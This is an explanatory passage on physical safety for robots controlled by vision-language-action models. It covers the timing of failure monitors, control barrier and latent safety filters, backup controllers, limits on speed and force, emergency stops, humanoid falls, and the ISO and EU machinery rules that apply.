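For *SAFE*, people watched recordings of failed rollouts and marked when they would have intervened. In simulation, the monitor often raised the alarm before that point. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step, before the robot had done anything wrong. An alarm that early is a prediction that the attempt will be difficult, which is useful if the robot can decline the task. The comparison somewhat favours the monitor, because people marked a frozen robot only after it had been stuck for a few seconds, and marked some slow but plausible attempts only at the very end. In the two real-arm failures described in the paper, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped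 from the gripper.

Ma and colleagues found that, at its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm time was earlier than the average time at which the robot departed from its task. Some alarms could still be late. If two robots depart from their tasks after 6 seconds and the alarms come after 1 second and 9 seconds, the average alarm is a second early, but one robot has been failing for 3 seconds before its alarm. A robot could also depart from its task without harming anything, by missing a grasp, or knock something over before it departs.

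Seligmann and colleagues measure the share of a rollout that has passed before the alarm, counting a missed failure as the whole rollout. They average this score over thresholds that trade precision against speed. VLA-FAIL scored between 0.08 and 0.49 on the real tasks. In a 40-second rollout, a score of 0.25 corresponds to an alarm after about 10 seconds. That would be early enough if the robot was going to hit a glass at 15 seconds, but too late if it was going to hit it at 6 seconds.

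Monitors may be too slow to catch some accidents. A mug that slips from a gripper 90 cm above the floor lands in 0.43 seconds. Monitors that read the policy's features can update their score only when the policy runs, and π0.7 may run only once every half-second, so the mug could land before the next update. For the models in ManiGuard that broke a rule almost as soon as they made contact, a useful alarm would have had to come before the robot touched anything.

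Running a monitor alongside ManiGuard's rule-checking program would give the warning time for each violation,

$$W = t_{\text{violation}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

The alarm is early enough only if $W$ is longer than the time the robot needs to respond and stop safely. A developer could report the share of violations that had enough warning, counting violations with no alarm as monitor failures.

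## Limiting and stopping a robot's actions

An alarm protects people only if it leads to a change in the robot's motion. Kim and colleagues count interventions triggered by a policy's uncertainty among the immature parts of robot safety. A safety filter is a separate program that checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out, and changes or blocks any it predicts will be unsafe. It doesn't depend on the policy's uncertainty. Robots also have simpler limits on speed, force and distance, and a way to stop.

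### The nearest safe action

A filter needs a safety margin $h(x)$, a number it computes from the state $x$ of the robot and its surroundings. The margin is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. For an arm near a glass, $h$ could be the distance between the gripper and the glass, minus 2 cm. The states with $h \ge 0$ form the safe set.

Checking that $h$ is positive now is not enough, because a fast robot may be too close to stop. A control barrier function therefore also limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

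$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the margin's rate of change and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha$ = 10 per second, a gripper may approach the glass at up to 1 m/s when the margin is 10 cm, at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm, and not at all at the edge of the safe set. The condition implies that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a margin that starts positive never reaches zero.

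At each step, the filter looks for the action closest to the policy's that meets this condition:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

The function $f$ describes how the state changes by itself and $g$ describes how the action affects it, so the left side of the constraint is $\dot h$. Suppose the margin is 2 cm and the policy's action would move the gripper at 0.5 m/s towards the glass and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways motion alone. It does not change actions that already meet the constraint.

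A computer can solve this problem quickly. In tests in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the filter took about 0.36 milliseconds per step, and the VLA took roughly 47 times as long.

### Switching to a backup controller

A filter can also hand control to a different program. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the robot in ordinary conditions, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the robot nears the edge of the safe set.

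Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, apply this idea to a policy that learns by trial and error on a real robot. They define a safe set of states and a smaller region inside it. When the robot reaches the edge of the inner region, a backup controller based on a physical model takes over. This controller must keep the robot within the safe set and return it to the inner region, where the learned policy resumes. The policy also trains on recordings of the backup's actions, so it gets examples of recovery without having to discover them through accidents. They tested the method in simulation and on a real four-legged robot.

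The space between the two boundaries allows for delays in sensing, computing and moving the motors. For example, suppose a robot may tilt by at most 20 degrees and the backup is triggered at 12. If the robot is tilting at 40 degrees a second and the backup needs 0.1 seconds to take effect, the robot reaches 16 degrees before the backup acts, which leaves 4 degrees in which to reverse the motion.

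A barrier filter usually disturbs the task less than switching to a backup controller, because it changes only the unsafe part of an action. Switching is easier to check, since engineers can examine the backup controller without analysing the learned policy. They still have to show that the backup can recover from every state in which it might take over.

### The filter has a reality gap too

Both methods use a model to predict what the robot will do next. If the model is wrong, the filter can allow a dangerous action.

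Suppose a wheeled robot is driving towards a person at $v$ = 2 m/s, and its filter calculates the stopping distance using a deceleration of $a$ = 5 m/s². The result is $v^2/2a$ = 0.40 m. On a wet floor the robot brakes at only 3 m/s² and needs 0.67 m. A delay of 0.1 seconds before the brakes respond adds another 0.20 m, for a total of 0.87 m. If the filter applies the brakes only when the robot is 0.40 m away, the robot hits the person at about 1.7 m/s.

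The developer could assume from the start that braking will be weak and delayed. The robot would then have to slow to about 1.3 m/s whenever it came within 0.40 m of someone, even on a dry floor.

Arms have the same problem. In the example with the glass, the filter assumes that the gripper reaches the commanded speed immediately. A gripper that follows the limit $v = \alpha h$ exactly has to brake at $\alpha v$, which is 10 m/s² at 1 m/s with $\alpha$ = 10. If the motors can't brake that hard, the margin $h$ can become negative even though every commanded speed was within the limit.

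Backup controllers also depend on their models. Mao and colleagues criticise earlier Simplex designs for assuming that the backup is safe, which may not be true in conditions such as freezing rain. Their backup updates its design while the robot runs, but such updates still depend on what the robot can measure.

Even an exact model doesn't remove all the danger, because a filter that correctly predicts a collision still has to find an action that avoids it. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) gave a filter a perfect copy of the simulator in which the robot was working. The share of safe rollouts rose in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination it rose from 40% to 63%, so more than a third of rollouts were still unsafe.

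### Filters around vision-language-action models

A VLA outputs movements but no map of obstacles, so a geometric filter has to build its own. Hu and colleagues' system, AEGIS, first uses a vision-language model to identify the object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. AEGIS then fits one ellipsoid around the object and another around the gripper, and $h$ is the distance between them.

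Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 in 1,600 simulated rollouts in which an obstacle stood near the target or in the robot's path. With AEGIS, the share of rollouts without a collision rose from 17% to 69%. Task success also rose, from 58% to 68%, partly because the robot without AEGIS often knocked obstacles into places where they hid the target. In the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54% to 46%. They also ran the system on a real arm, but published that comparison as a video without collision rates.

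Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) provide better hardware evidence in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They used a similar filter on a Franka arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always on the direct path. Without the filter, the robot hit the obstacle in every rollout, and with it there were no collisions. The table shows how often the robot completed the task. Each figure is based on 20 rollouts.

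| Task and model | No filter | Filter | Filter, varied demonstrations | Filter, avoidance demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With ordinary training, π0.5 was safe when filtered but rarely finished the task. The filter pushed the arm away from the demonstrated path, and the policy had not learned how to finish from there. Hu and colleagues saw the same problem in simulation, for example when the filter had lifted the arm higher than it usually went in training. Without the filter, the policy hit the obstacle every time it succeeded, so its unfiltered success rates overstate how well it performed.

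Huang and colleagues largely solved this by changing the demonstrations without adding more. In one version, people completed the task along curved or offset paths with no obstacle present. In the other, they steered around an obstacle by passing above it, to its left and to its right. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. A π0.5 policy trained on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer closed the drawer safely in 65% of rollouts, compared with 5% after ordinary demonstrations alone.

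The varied demonstrations could not replace the filter. Without it, the two retrained versions of π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 80% and 65% of sponge rollouts, and in 50% and 35% when the obstacle was unfamiliar.

The table covers 240 filtered rollouts, each with one stationary obstacle that the cameras could see. None had a collision, which rules out an average collision rate above about 1.2% under those conditions.

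Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a harder case, in which the filter tracks a moving obstacle and protects the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. On a small real arm running π0.5, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 rollouts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 rollouts with the filter and 13 without it. Chance alone would produce such a large difference in contacts only about 1% of the time, but a person carried the obstacle, so its movements were not identical in the two groups.

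In simulation, the filter cut collisions from 66% to 27% and left task success almost unchanged. The benchmark counts any displacement of more than 1 mm as a collision, so these figures include very light nudges. The share of rollouts in which the simulator recorded contact between the robot and the obstacle fell from 54% to 13%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as misidentifying an obstacle or underestimating its size. Agarwal and Raghunathan's results suggest that better perception would help less than this implies. In one test with moving obstacles, the robot collided in 46% of rollouts without the filter and 22% with it. Giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion lowered the rate only to 18%. The filter only approximates how the arm's links move, and it doesn't account for the obstacle's speed when choosing an action.

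Some errors are more serious than an average can show. In 6 of 624 rollouts, Agarwal and Raghunathan's system named the wrong object and protected it instead of the right one. When the filter finds no action that meets its conditions, the system carries out the policy's original action. A robot working near people should have a safer fallback for those cases, such as slowing down.

Collision checks also need to include objects the robot is holding, because a long knife can hit something while the gripper stays well clear. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm with sample points and adds more around an object once the robot grasps it. In simulation, its filter raised the share of rollouts without a collision from 23% to 91%. Its guarantee applies only if the cameras never underestimate the space that obstacles occupy and the motors follow the filter's commands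 closely enough.

### What a geometric filter cannot see

A geometric filter treats a cup of boiling water the same as an empty cup of the same shape. If the filter can change the gripper's angle as well as its position, it may tip the cup to avoid hitting a vase and spill the water on someone's hand, which does not count as a collision.

Distance also doesn't describe how an object will break. A filter could keep a paper cup away from every obstacle while the fingers crush it. A wet mug may slip even if the gripper never comes near anything else. Agarwal and Raghunathan point out that tasks in which the robot has to touch the hazardous object need more than a region to keep out of. A robot washing a knife, for example, has to touch it.

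Developers can add constraints for known hazards, such as "keep this cup within 10 degrees of upright", but the system has to recognise that the cup is full and hot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts fast geometric filters with slower systems that use a language model to turn written safety rules into formal ones. A slow system could identify the hot cup before the robot picks it up, and a fast filter could then limit the tilt. The robot would still be unprotected from hazards that the language model missed or that appeared after its check.

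### Learning a filter from images

Another approach is to show a program images of failures and let it learn which actions lead to them. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced this kind of filter, known as a latent safety filter. A neural network called a world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers $z$ and predicts how an action $a$ will change it. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failures. Training then computes

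$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f$ is the world model's prediction. $V(z)$ is the lowest margin the robot will reach from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If it is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. The filter predicts the result of the policy's action and switches to a learned safe action if $V$ would fall too low.

Switching can stop the robot from doing its job. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) had a real arm pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. The switching filter prevented the spill but also kept the robot from lifting the bag. Their filter instead makes small corrections, as a geometric filter does. This required a smoother margin, because a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives nearly the same score to all safe states and so doesn't show which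 of two actions is less risky. On hardware, the robot completed the task safely 80% of the time with their filter, compared with 38% with switching.

The world model can be wrong in situations it has rarely encountered. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car enters a forbidden area that is missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so the filter lets it continue. The paper's method, UNISafe, trains several predictors and treats situations where they strongly disagree as failures that the robot must avoid. SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators similarly, but during training.

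In a test of UNISafe, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The robot failed in 41% of trials with no filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. It ran out of time in another 8% of trials with UNISafe, compared with 1% with the ordinary filter. With a variant of UNISafe that didn't separate uncertainty due to limited training data from randomness, the robot failed in slightly fewer trials (18%) but left 28% unfinished.

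On a real robot arm playing Jenga, UNISafe also reduced failures when the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had previously toppled the tower. The training data included 90 failed attempts, far more than a developer could safely collect for a hazard such as scalding water. UNISafe also has no guarantee for the system as a whole, and its predictors can all make the same wrong prediction.

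Filters that follow written constraints are less mature. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that a single filter could enforce several such constraints to a useful degree. But when the filter worked from images, collision rates remained high in a grabbing task and a wiping task.

### Limits on speed, force and distance

Simple limits, such as a maximum speed, work even if the robot's policy doesn't recognise the danger. For about three quarters of a second after a person's hand appears, π0.7's commands may not take it into account. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 75 cm in that time, while one limited to 0.25 m/s travels about 19 cm.

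Force limits work similarly. A cap on the torque,

$$|\tau| \le \tau_{\max}$$

stops the PD controllers from pushing ever harder if something blocks the arm. It does little about the first moment of a collision, when the moving arm's momentum matters more. If a part of the robot strikes a person who is free to move, the peak force is roughly

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

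where $v$ is the speed of impact, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the moving masses of robot and person. For a 10 kg arm, a 40 kg torso and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, the force is about 450 N at 1 m/s and 110 N at 0.25 m/s. Both figures assume a blunt surface. A knife concentrates the force on a tiny area, so a limit that is safe for a padded gripper may not be safe for a gripper holding a blade.

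The third option is to stop before anyone comes within reach. If a person walks towards the robot at speed $v_h$ and the robot moves towards the person at $v_r$, the robot must start to stop when they are still at least

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + b + c$$

apart. Here $t_r$ is the reaction time, $t_s$ the stopping time, $b$ the braking distance and $c$ an allowance for sensor errors. With $v_h$ = 1.6 m/s, $v_r$ = 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, the distance is 0.89 m plus the allowance. This formula has a reality gap as well, since worn brakes or a heavier load lengthen $t_s$ and $b$.

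### Stopping without causing harm

Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop halts it but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Someone also has to notice the danger and reach the emergency stop button. If that takes one second, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels a metre before the stop begins.

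An arm bolted to a table can usually stop safely because brakes hold its joints in place. But a stopped arm may keep a person's hand trapped, or drop a pan if its gripper needs power to hold on. A robot also has to stay stopped until someone has checked that it can move safely. The Cruise taxi stopped, but then dragged the woman beneath it as it pulled over.

A humanoid can't simply cut its power, because it balances by constantly moving its joints. If its joints hold rigid but stop correcting its balance, it falls roughly like an upside-down pendulum. Its tilt $\theta$ grows as

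$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 \cosh\left(\sqrt{g/L}\;t\right)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the initial tilt and $L$ the height of the centre of mass. With $L$ = 0.9 m, a robot that starts at rest with a tilt of 5 degrees reaches 40 degrees in about 0.8 seconds. If it falls like a rigid pole 1.7 m tall, its head reaches the floor at about 7 m/s.

A humanoid robot has less far to fall if it kneels before its power is cut. A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.9 m has about 530 J of potential energy to lose in a fall to the floor. If kneeling lowers its centre of mass to 0.5 m, about 290 J remain, and the robot may not fall at all if its knees and feet support it. Kneeling and then cutting the power is a category 1 stop, but it works only if the robot still has power, working motors and enough time to kneel.

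When a robot can't avoid falling, it can try to control the fall by bending its legs to lower its centre of mass, turning away from people and making its arms less stiff so that they don't hit anyone hard. To do this, it must detect where people are and how it is falling, and the fall may be unlike those a learned falling policy was trained on. Keeping people out of reach of a fall is safer, but for a humanoid 1.7 m tall, that means a distance of at least 1.7 m in every direction plus the reach of an outstretched arm, and few homes have that much space.

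### What standards and law require

ISO 10218:2025 is the current international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The standard requires an emergency stop and a protective stop, which sensors can trigger automatically. Its reliability requirements for safety functions are more explicit than those in the 2011 edition. It also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on contact force and separation distance. It does not include a test of how well a learned policy performs in unfamiliar scenes.

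Safety functions must be far more reliable than anyone has shown a VLA to be. Performance level d, a common grade, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 300 years on one robot. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of simple components and the way those components back each other up. A practical design therefore lets the policy choose the movements and leaves the safety functions to separate, conventional hardware and software.

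This division works less well for humanoids, because the controller that keeps the robot upright is essential to safety. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, on legs or wheels. It was still a draft in late 2026, so manufacturers had no finished international standard written for these robots.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It is already law, but its main duties for manufacturers did not yet apply in late 2026. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy, it requires that

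- the control system does not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space;
- software-based safety systems can record data on their safety decisions, which must be kept for a year;
- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

An independent body must also assess systems that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to perform a safety function. A VLA that only moves dishes, and relies on a conventional speed limit and emergency stop for safety, would probably not need assessment under this rule. A latent safety filter might, because its purpose is to prevent harm. The rule's scope depends heavily on the term "self-evolving", which clearly covers a system that keeps learning after its sale but is harder to apply to one whose network no longer changes.
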